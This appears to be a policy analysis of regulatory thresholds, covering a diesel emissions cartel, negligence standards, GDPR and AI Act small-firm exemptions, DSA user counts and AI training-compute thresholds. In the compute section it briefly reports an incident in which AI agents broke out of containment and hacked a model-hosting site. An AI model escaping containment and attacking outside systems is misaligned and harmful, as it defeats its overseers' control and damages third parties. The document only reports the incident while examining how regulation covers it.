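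Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that the carmakers did this by agreeing on the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common view of average AdBlue consumption and exchanged commercially sensitive information. Each company could then be fairly sure that no rival would advertise a much cleaner diesel. In the Commission's view, they already had the technology to make cleaner ones.

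Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to DieselNet, a trade publication, this was the first EU cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. The Commission reduced the fines by 20%, according to *Car emissions case*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin.

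This case fits the ratchet effect less well than the American one. EU law had already set the period's emission limits in 2007, so the carmakers could not have changed them by holding back. They may have worried about later limits, but they could also have wanted to avoid the space and cost of larger tanks. The case does show that several firms able to exceed a legal minimum can end up treating it as a maximum.

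Companies' claims to regulators about feasibility also deserve some skepticism. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that the car industry typically opposed emission rules as too costly or technically infeasible. In most cases, it found, regulators phased the rules in gradually or the effect on vehicle costs was modest. A regulator that accepts the industry's initial claims may therefore set standards too low. But exaggerating costs is easier than hiding ability, because a company can build an excellent device and still call it expensive.

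### When courts expect more of the expert

Courts have long had to decide whether to judge people's negligence by their own abilities. In Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case of 1837, a man whose haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages argued that he had acted on his own best judgment. The court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent person. Courts vary more in how they treat people who know more than usual. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats exceptional skill or knowledge as something to consider when deciding whether a person took reasonable care. A chemist who knows that a solvent can explode cannot excuse careless storage by saying that most people would not have known.

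Holding a firm to what it knows or can do is fair to victims, but it can make expertise less attractive. In *The reasonable person standard*, Endres and Friehe (2014) compared a standard of care fitted to each firm's own costs with one based on an ordinary firm, when firms can invest in cheaper ways of being careful. They found that the ordinary-firm standard may encourage more investment, even though the fitted standard leads each firm to take the right amount of care with the technology it has.

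Suppose a firm that carries out x inspections a month can expect to do harm of 100/x, and each inspection costs 4. Total cost is lowest at five inspections, which cost 20 and leave expected harm of 20. If a new sensor cut the cost of an inspection to 1, ten inspections would be best, costing 10 and leaving expected harm of 10. The total would fall from 40 to 20, so the sensor would be worth 20 to society.

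Under strict liability, the firm pays for both the inspections and the harm, so the sensor is worth 20 to the firm as well. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard pays only for its inspections. If the court tailors the standard to the firm, it will expect five inspections without the sensor and ten with it. If the court bases the standard on an ordinary firm without the sensor, it will expect five in both cases.

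| Rule | Firm's cost without the sensor | Firm's cost with the sensor | Most the firm would pay for the sensor | Harm to others with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Negligence, standard fitted to the firm | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Negligence, ordinary standard | 20 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

If the sensor costs 12 to develop, the firm will develop it under the ordinary standard but not under the fitted one. The total cost to society is then 37 under the ordinary standard (12 for research, 5 for inspections and 20 for harm) and 40 under the fitted one. If the sensor costs 8 to develop, the firm will develop it under both standards, and the fitted standard is better, with a total cost of 28 instead of 33. Neither standard does as well as strict liability in both cases, because strict liability gives the firm the full benefit of its research.

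Under a fitted standard, a firm can even lose by making safety cheaper. Suppose a machine guard costs 60 and would prevent harm of 50. A court will not expect the firm to install it, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. If the firm's engineers cut the cost to 40, the court will now expect it. Society gains 10, but the firm pays 40 where it previously paid nothing. The carmaker whose device becomes compulsory once it works is in a similar position.

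Later work suggests that the details of the rule matter a great deal. In *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, Endres and Friehe (2012) found that two competing firms' incentives to invest under negligence depend on whether the standard is specific to each firm, when the policy maker sets it, and whether precautions last. In *Innovative negligence rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) found that when a court cannot verify the cost of a new safety technology, no standard leads firms to make the best decisions about adopting it, and they may adopt too much or too little.

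Guerra and Hlobil show that a court can adjust the standard to a person's risk type and accident record without weakening the incentive to meet it. The problem above can still arise, though. A firm that already has the sensor prefers ten inspections to a lawsuit, but knowing that the court will expect ten may have made it less keen to develop the sensor.

All of this work is theoretical, so it shows that fitted standards can discourage safety research but does not measure how often they do. Other policies could also make up for the lost incentive. Endres (2014) examines combining liability with research subsidies. The subsidies address a different shortfall, since a firm that pays for research does not receive its full value when rivals can copy the safer technique.

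### Do other rewards for knowledge make up the difference?

A firm that learns more about its risks can avoid lawsuits, pay lower insurance premiums and reassure its customers. The law expects more of a surgeon than of a passer-by, but people still train as surgeons because patients pay for the skill. If these rewards are large enough, a rule that penalizes knowledge will do little to discourage firms from learning.

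Liability gave chemical companies a weaker reason to test than it gives most manufacturers. Cancers can appear decades after exposure, and a worker may have handled many substances, so it can be hard to trace an illness to one product. In the earlier example, expected damages made ignorance cost 20 on average, more than the 11 for testing. If only a quarter of the victims can trace their illness to the product, ignorance costs 5 and the firm does not test. Asbestos makers eventually paid enormous sums, and many went bankrupt, but the claims came long after most of the exposure. Insurers face the same delay because they can raise premiums for a bad record only after claims arrive.

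Companies sometimes give customers data that the law does not require. In 1998 the EPA, industry and environmental groups began a voluntary program called the High Production Volume Challenge. According to GAO, companies started to provide basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, but did not agree to provide tests for 300 of the chemicals originally on the list. The program suggests that reputation and public pressure can work for well-known, profitable chemicals. Taking part also exposed companies to little regulatory risk, because the EPA would still have had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict any of the chemicals. For new chemicals, which have small sales and no public profile, the same incentives produced health or safety data in only about 15% of notices.

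Cars are a harder test of the argument, because exhaust mostly harms people other than the buyer. Drivers notice having to refill the AdBlue tank but cannot see the nitrogen oxides. Even so, competition rewarded ability to some degree. The German carmakers apparently thought that one of them might gain by offering a cleaner diesel, or one that cleaned its exhaust with fewer refills. Otherwise they would have had little reason to suppress that competition by coordinating tank sizes for five years.

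## Do the small-company exemptions in European digital law reward staying small or opaque?

REACH ties its testing duties to tonnage, so a company can avoid a test by selling slightly less of a chemical. Three European digital laws use other measures. The GDPR exempts some organizations from record-keeping based on their headcount. The AI Act gives several kinds of relief to companies with few staff and low turnover. The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

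### The GDPR's 250-employee line

Article 30 of the GDPR requires an organization to keep a written record of why it uses personal data, whose data it holds, who receives it and, where possible, when it will delete it. Article 30(5) excuses organizations with fewer than 250 employees, except for processing that is risky, sensitive or more than occasional.

The conditions remove most of the relief. WP29's position paper points out that even a small organization regularly handles data about its own staff, so it must record that processing. The same reasoning covers a customer database or a monthly newsletter. A firm with 249 employees should therefore already have records for payroll, sick leave, customers and suppliers. When it hires one more person, it only has to add records of occasional and harmless processing, such as the joinery's list of open-day visitors. In the notch model, this compliance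 cost is close to zero, and almost no firm would turn away business to avoid it.

Some small firms probably keep no records even when the law requires them, because the 250-employee threshold is easier to remember than the conditions attached to it. These firms are misreading the law rather than staying small to avoid it, but the effect on the regulator is the same, since a data-protection authority that asks for their records will get none.

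### Raising the line to 1,000

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the record-keeping exemption to organizations with fewer than 750 employees, which would need to keep records only of processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. In a joint opinion that July, the EU's data-protection authorities accepted the aim as long as people's protection did not fall. They asked why the Commission chose 750 after first consulting them about 500, and wanted public authorities excluded from the exemption.

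Parliament and the Council excluded public authorities but raised the limit to 1,000 employees in their agreed text, which still awaits formal adoption by the Council. The text also raises the ceilings that define a small mid-cap in other parts of the package. The Commission had proposed fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*. The agreed ceilings are 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets.

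The new conditions will affect more firms than the new headcount limit. Most European companies already had fewer than 250 employees but still had to keep records of their payroll processing. Under the narrower conditions in the agreed text, they usually will not. The Council of the European Union adds in the explanatory recitals that handling sensitive data to meet employment-law duties does not by itself require a record, so a 40-person firm would no longer have to document that it files its staff's sick notes.

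The reform also turns a nearly harmless threshold into a real jump in obligations. A firm with 999 employees and only low-risk processing will need no records at all, but with one more employee it will have to record all its processing. If it has 40 kinds of processing and each entry costs €150 a year to maintain, the duty costs €6,000 a year. At an average of €40,000 per employee, the firm's wage bill is €40 million, so the duty adds 0.015%. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French duties at 50 employees came to about 0.4% of the wage bill, and even at that level Askenazy and colleagues found little sign of slower growth. A firm that wanted to stop at 1,001 employees might stop at 999 instead, but few other firms would notice.

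The range also contains few firms. Small mid-caps account for 6% of employment in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. The Czech news report *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (První zprávy, 2026) puts their number at nearly 38,000 under the Commission's original definition and the expected savings at €380 million a year. The package behind those savings also covers securities, batteries and digital product documents, so record-keeping can account for only part of them.

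A company could also respond by splitting itself up. The same package exempts companies with a turnover below €200 million from checking their battery supply chains, unless their whole group exceeds that figure. The record-keeping exemption has no such clause and refers only to an organization "employing fewer than 1000 persons", so a group could argue that each subsidiary counts separately. It also sets no limit on turnover, so a firm with 300 staff and billions in revenue qualifies. No one seems to have documented a company splitting itself to avoid keeping GDPR records, and the legal fees would exceed the €6,000 a year that the records cost.

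Like the old condition, the high-risk condition favors firms that do not look closely at their own processing. The agreed text limits this by referring to cases already listed in Article 35 of the GDPR, such as large-scale use of health data or systematic monitoring of public places, which a firm can recognize without an assessment. For risks outside the list, a firm that looks harder still ends up with more duties. A firm without the record also has less to examine, since WP29 regarded the record as a useful basis for analyzing risk. The lighter paperwork therefore reduces safety somewhat, though the basic duties to protect the data are unchanged.

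### Duties that rise with risk and cost

Most of the GDPR has no headcount threshold. Article 24 requires measures appropriate to the nature and scale of the processing and to the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 25, on building privacy into products from the start, and Article 32, on security, also take account of the state of the art and the cost of the measures.

A fertility clinic with 12 staff and thousands of medical files needs stronger security under Article 32 of the GDPR than a cement works that employs 900 people and holds little personal data beyond its payroll. A rule based only on headcount would put the heavier duty on the cement works. The GDPR avoids this only because its record-keeping exemption for small organizations doesn't cover those that handle sensitive data.

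A duty of this kind has no threshold for a firm to stay below. If appropriate security costs €2 a year for each customer file, a firm that goes from 9,999 files to 10,000 spends €2 more. It may still grow a little less than it would with no duty, as firms do under any cost that rises with size, but it can't save a lump sum by stopping at a particular size. Firms should therefore not bunch at any one size, and economists who look for bunching would miss whatever effect the duty has.

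The drawback is uncertainty, because a company can easily count its employees but may need a consultant to work out which measures are "appropriate". The consultant's fee is a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most. The cost factor also helps them less than it seems to. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced WP29 in 2018, says in its guidelines on Article 25 that being unable to afford compliance is no excuse, though a company may choose a cheaper measure if it is effective.

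These flexible duties can still penalize firms for knowing more. Under Article 33, an organization must tell the authority about a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm with good intrusion monitoring detects more breaches than one without it, so it has more to report. Article 32 partly offsets this, because a firm that can't detect intrusions has probably already failed in its security duty. But the authority will usually learn of that failure only after a breach comes to light some other way.

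In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed narrowing this duty, so that organizations would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), governments agreed their position on the wider package of data and cyber-reporting rules in October 2026, and negotiations were still under way at the end of the year. A narrower duty would make it less burdensome to watch for intrusions, but authorities would know less about the smaller ones.

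### What the GDPR did to small firms

Studies of the GDPR's economic effects mostly find that small firms did worse than large ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of the year, but they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

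In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) studied companies in 61 countries and found that those exposed to the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. The loss of profits was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. They compared the store over time, and it was changing for other reasons too, so the law may not explain all of the decline.

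This is good evidence for the fixed-cost argument, and it also suggests that the GDPR's exemption for small firms achieved little. Small firms lost ground anyway, which is unsurprising because the exemption covers only one form of paperwork, and little of that. A website operator who drops a small advertising supplier is worried about its own liability for what the supplier does, and the supplier's small size doesn't reduce that liability.

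None of these studies tests whether firms stay below 250 employees. Bunching there would be hard to attribute to digital law, because the EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) uses the same number, along with a limit of €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. That definition determines access to subsidies and relief under many other laws. The threshold is also less sharp than it looks, since a firm normally loses SME status only after exceeding the limits two years in a row.

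Lawmakers have offered little evidence of their own on whether firms stay small to keep the exemptions. The Council of the European Union describes a "cliff-effect that may arise" when firms outgrow SME status, but does not estimate how many limit their growth to avoid it. It also notes that small mid-caps tend to grow faster than SMEs. We would expect this whether or not the threshold deters growth, because the firms above it are the ones that grew.

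### What the AI Act lightens for small companies

The AI Act's heaviest duties for ordinary companies concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like lifts. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market under its own name is called the provider. It must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. It must also document all this and run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for meeting the rules.

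The Act always gave smaller providers some help, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended that help. Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Provision | What changes for the company | Who qualifies after the Omnibus |
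|---|---|---|
| Article 11, technical documentation | A simplified form that official assessors must accept | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Article 62, support | Training, lower assessment fees and priority access to sandboxes (supervised test programs) | SMEs; small mid-caps also get sandbox priority |
| Article 63, quality management | A simpler way to meet some elements | All SMEs; previously only firms with fewer than 10 staff |
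| Article 99(6), fines | A lower maximum | SMEs; the Commission proposed adding small mid-caps |
| Articles 9 to 15, the safety requirements | Nothing | Nobody |

The last row is the most important. A recruitment tool made by six people must meet the same standards for data, oversight and accuracy as one made by a multinational. Article 63 states this expressly, and adds that a company using simpler quality management must still monitor its system after sale and report serious incidents. Small companies get relief in how they prove compliance. A shorter file may still omit something an assessor would have wanted to see, so the distinction between lighter paperwork and lighter safety isn't perfectly clear, but it is much clearer here than in a law that exempts small firms outright.

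ACT, a trade group that lobbies for small app and software companies, agrees that the main burden remains. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomed the Omnibus but complained that complying for a single high-risk product could still cost hundreds of thousands of euros, a figure it attributes to the Commission's impact assessments. Because this cost applies to companies of any size, a company can avoid it by not making high-risk products, but not by staying under 250 employees.

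Fines are the exception, because the maximum jumps when a company outgrows SME status. The maximum for breaching a high-risk duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. A firm with 240 staff and €45 million in turnover can therefore be fined up to €1.35 million. If it grows to 300 staff and €60 million, the maximum rises to €15 million, about eleven times as much.

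This notch mostly affects firms that expect to break the rules. If the firm in the example has a 1% chance each year of a maximum fine, growing raises its expected penalty by €136,500 a year. The chance is much smaller if it complies. Authorities must also consider a company's size when they set a fine, so actual fines should rise far less steeply than the maximum. The Commission's proposal to extend the lower cap to small mid-caps would move the jump to a higher turnover and shrink it. The maximum would go from €4.5 million to €15 million at €150 million in turnover, instead of from €1.5 million to €15 million at €50 million. The two limits are equal at €500 million, where 3% of turnover is €15 million.

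The Omnibus also defines small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees, following a 2025 Commission recommendation, while the Omnibus IV package that changes the GDPR uses 1,000. A software company with 800 staff will therefore count as a small mid-cap when it documents its use of customer data but as a large enterprise when it documents its AI. The agreed Omnibus IV text requires the Commission to review these definitions within five years, with a view to harmonizing them.

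Nobody can have observed firms avoiding the high-risk duties by staying small, because the duties do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. (The Act's separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models already applies.)

### Describing a system as low-risk

A company has more to gain by keeping its product out of the high-risk class, and it makes the initial classification itself. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system in a listed field such as recruitment can conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only tidies up data for a human decision. The provider must document this assessment, give it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but reduced the information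 the provider must enter.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not count. For example, a camera that slows a factory machine's motor when a hand comes close has a safety function if the maker markets it as protecting workers. If the maker markets a similar camera as reducing jams, the case is less clear, although workers may come to rely on it just as much.

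Providers often have room to argue for a lighter classification. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, assessed 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. Many of those cases were genuinely ambiguous, so a provider that chooses the lighter reading isn't necessarily evading its obligations. But the documentation requirement gives a company little reason to investigate further once it has reached the convenient answer.

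Article 80 of the AI Act lets an authority fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the requirements. The authority must first find the system, then show that the provider misclassified it for that purpose. Finding it is harder when a company claims its system is outside the listed high-risk fields altogether, because the system then has no entry in the database, whereas one wrongly registered as low-risk does.

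### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets from most of the duties for online platforms, such as running a complaints system. They lose this exemption if their service reaches an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, so a company of 30 people with 50 million users gets the full set of duties. The Commission then designates the service as very large, and starting four months later its provider must assess every year how it might spread illegal content or affect elections, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

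Each platform counts its own users and must publish its average number of monthly users at least every six months. The count includes people who see or hear content on the platform without an account. Private messages fall outside the legal definition of a platform, so a service that offers both public content and private messaging has to decide which of its users to include.

The best-known dispute is over Telegram, a messaging service that combines private chats with public channels that can reach millions of people. In February 2024 it reported 41 million monthly users in the EU, just under the 45 million threshold. That August it gave no number and said only that the parts of its service that might count as a platform had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Financial Times reported that Commission officials doubted this and that the Commission's own research center was examining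 the figures. The law allows Telegram to exclude private chats. The doubt was about how many of its users never open a public channel, which only Telegram can measure directly.

Meta made the same separation for WhatsApp and reported about 46.8 million users of its public channels for the second half of 2024, which was above the threshold. The Commission designated the service in January 2026. Pornhub reported 33 million users for the six months to July 2023, which was below the threshold, but the Commission designated it that December because it can rely on any available information, not only the company's own count.

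In these cases, platforms published user figures below the 45 million threshold, and the Commission then doubted or rejected them. The cases don't show whether the companies undercounted deliberately or just chose the reading of an unclear definition that suited them. No one has shown a platform turning users away to stay under the threshold. That would be a strange choice for a social network, because each extra user brings in revenue and makes the network more attractive to the others. Growth can also be too fast for any such plan. OpenAI reported 41.3 million EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September.

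A service must stay below the user threshold for a full year before the Commission lifts its designation as very large, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in 2025. A brief drop in users is therefore not enough to end the designation.

Meta and TikTok went to court over how the Commission calculated their user numbers, which partly determine the supervisory fee that designated services pay. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set the method in a formal legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to do so.

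A week earlier, the same court had ruled on a claim by Zalando, a German online fashion shop, that it should be under the threshold. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part is a platform. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of its sales. The court held that the Commission could presume all 83 million had seen the other sellers' products, since Zalando could not tell which visitors had. A platform that cannot separate its users must therefore count all of them by default, which gives it a reason to learn who sees what. Telegram would have the same reason if the Commission applied this presumption to its public channels.

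## Do training-compute thresholds change how developers train and what they disclose?

An AI developer decides how much computing to spend on a model before training starts, whereas an online platform cannot easily choose how many people will use it. The developer also counts the operations itself and rarely publishes the total. If a duty depends on that total, a developer could train a little less to avoid it, and few outsiders would notice.

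### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models early, ideally before release. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. For example, 10,000 chips each performing 500 trillion operations a second will reach about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. By contrast, nobody knows how many users a model has until after its release.

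Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to test their models. And training compute used to track capability fairly well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, noted that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The essay suggested setting the threshold just above the compute used for existing models, testing every model that crossed it for dangerous abilities, and raising the threshold if the tests found none.

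Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a similar case that year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They considered compute the best available first filter, partly because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and argued that it should not be the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, says there is no strong technical basis for the US threshold of 10^26 operations or the EU's lower one of 10^25. According to the paper, the US government first used its figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first to do so, in February 2025.

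### What changes at 10^25 operations in the EU

Under the AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the developer must also evaluate it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A developer who releases such a model openly also loses an exemption from some of the ordinary paperwork. The EU's code of practice concentrates on four dangers, which the Center for Data Innovation lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

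A developer that notifies the Commission of such a model can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer may therefore have a better case once its rivals have released a more capable model.

The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 operations in the class, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and how many people use the model. The Act presumes a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 can't be sure of escaping the duties, particularly if its model sells well. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

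### How much would a developer give up to stay below?

The extra duties make 10^25 operations a notch, so the reasoning about firms that stop growing at 90 units also applies to training runs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that every tenfold increase in compute adds $200 million to a model's lifetime sales, and that compute cost is proportional to the amount used. A developer maximizing sales minus compute cost will spend about $87 million on compute (200 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), because beyond that point extra compute costs more than it earns. The table shows what such a developer would lose by stopping at 10^25 operations, depending on how large a run it would otherwise have chosen.

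| Planned training run | Sales lost by stopping at 10^25 | Compute cost saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $8.3 million | $7.9 million | $0.4 million |
| 1.25 × 10^25 | $19.4 million | $17.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $60.2 million | $43.4 million | $16.8 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | $139.8 million | $69.5 million | $70.3 million |

If the duties cost $2 million per model, stopping training below the threshold is worthwhile only for runs planned at up to about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. If they cost $20 million, the limit rises to about 2.15 × 10^25. Cutting short a run planned at 1.25 × 10^25 would produce a model almost as capable as the planned one, so the public would lose the safety testing and gain very little.

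Leading developers would not stay in this range for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites research that average model size has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. At that rate, a developer whose best run is 10^25 operations today would want 1.25 × 10^25 in about two months. Avoidance therefore seems more plausible for smaller developers, whose plans stay near the threshold for longer, than for the companies lawmakers mainly had in mind. The example counts only the cost of compliance, and a developer that expects the required tests to reveal something damaging has more reason to stay below the threshold.

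### How many models the thresholds will cover

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two of those with more than 10^26. To forecast how these numbers would grow, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total computing for AI, assumed that 40% of it (30% from 2027) would go into training released models, and divided that computing among large and small models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

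Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. This count is much more stable than the number of models above a fixed compute threshold, which they forecast will grow mostly because everyone's models are getting larger.

Kumar and Manning's forecast could be higher or lower than the number of models the AI Act will cover. Some Chinese models will never be sold in Europe, and the Act may not apply to video generators, but companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties, which would raise the number. Kumar and Manning also mention that the rules could make releasing a model above the threshold less attractive. A company might train the same model but keep it off the European market, and a researcher looking only for smaller training runs would miss this. Their data come from the research group Epoch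 AI's public database of notable models, which includes many estimates of compute. In late 2026, one of the largest developers said that outsiders had been overestimating its compute.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. He expected that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, models could improve faster even if training runs did not grow much.

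McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 training-compute threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute figure. Anthropic had supported the law but has since proposed a 10^25 threshold for large developers.

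The disclosure has less effect in Europe. McCandlish expected a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them exceed it and so already fall under the EU's presumption.

A frontier model could fall below a threshold because its developer limited training compute to avoid the duties, or because the developer needed less compute to reach the same capability. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations last year needs 10^26 this year.

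Several facts suggest that efficiency explains most of the Claude figures. A company limiting its training runs to stay under 10^26 would stop just short of that threshold, much as the French firms declared 49 employees, but McCandlish said that some models were far below it. Limiting runs should also produce slightly weaker models, yet some of these models were among the best in the world. Keeping most models under 10^26 would reduce a developer's duties only to a limited extent. California treats a company as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so smaller models would escape only the duties that apply to individual models. Anthropic is also asking for a lower threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect it more than most other developers.

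These points are not conclusive, because nearly all the information comes from Anthropic. A developer that trains efficiently can still be avoiding a threshold if it could have put its savings into a bigger run and a stronger model but stopped at the threshold instead. The best evidence would be internal plans showing how large a run the company intended and whether it scaled back after a law appeared. Without these, researchers could compare run sizes before and after each law took effect, using the approach Ewens and colleagues applied to listed companies. They could also check whether companies subject to a threshold had spare computing capacity they chose not to use.

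Kumar and Manning's work could provide the baseline for a bunching study. From 2017 to 2023, before any of these rules applied, each tenfold range of model size received about eight to thirteen times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range held roughly as many models as the one below. A pile of models just under 10^25 would therefore stand out, but only if the compute figures were accurate. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25, and the pile would not be visible. Anthropic disclosed only that most models were below 10^26 and gave no figure for any of them, so its disclosure doesn't establish a cluster either.

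### Estimating what developers keep secret

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret because competitors could use it to learn how they work, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it had a competitive downside. Outsiders therefore estimate it from prices, hardware and profit margins. These estimates have typically been too high for Claude, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

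The LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) shows how uncertain such estimates are. Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated that the Opus 4 generation of Claude took about 3 × 10^26 operations, now thinks it may have needed about half as many chips as he had supposed. He had inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic seemed to earn by running it. To fit the new information, he changed his guesses about the chips' number format, how fully the chips were used, and how much text the model was trained on relative to its size. Several combinations of these could produce the same price. He also noted that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest ones may well have exceeded 10^26.

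French firms understated their size to the authorities, whereas here the public overestimated the size of models and so wrongly believed that the laws covered them. Secrecy about model size hid this gap in the rules. It could also hide avoidance, because a company that stays under a threshold does not have to report anything.

The EU's notification duty helps identify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Neither gives outsiders the compute figure. If a developer says its model is below the threshold, the Commission receives no notice and would have to ask for information. When California's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. For now, that verification is difficult.

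Thresholds probably have little effect on this secrecy, because competition already gave companies a strong reason to hide their compute before any law used it. But companies close to a threshold have an additional reason, since publishing a figure such as 9.5 × 10^25 operations would invite questions.

### Limiting pretraining loss instead

If compute no longer tracks capability well, regulators might measure something closer to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes one candidate. Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text) across an enormous collection of writing. Pretraining loss measures how bad its predictions are on text it has not seen, so lower is better. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer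 rewards it for good results.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the testing group METR, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects a further jump in capabilities as the loss approaches 0.70. He proposed that companies agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and cross each one only when they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

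Unlike training compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered loss a better guide than compute for this reason. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected in his reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

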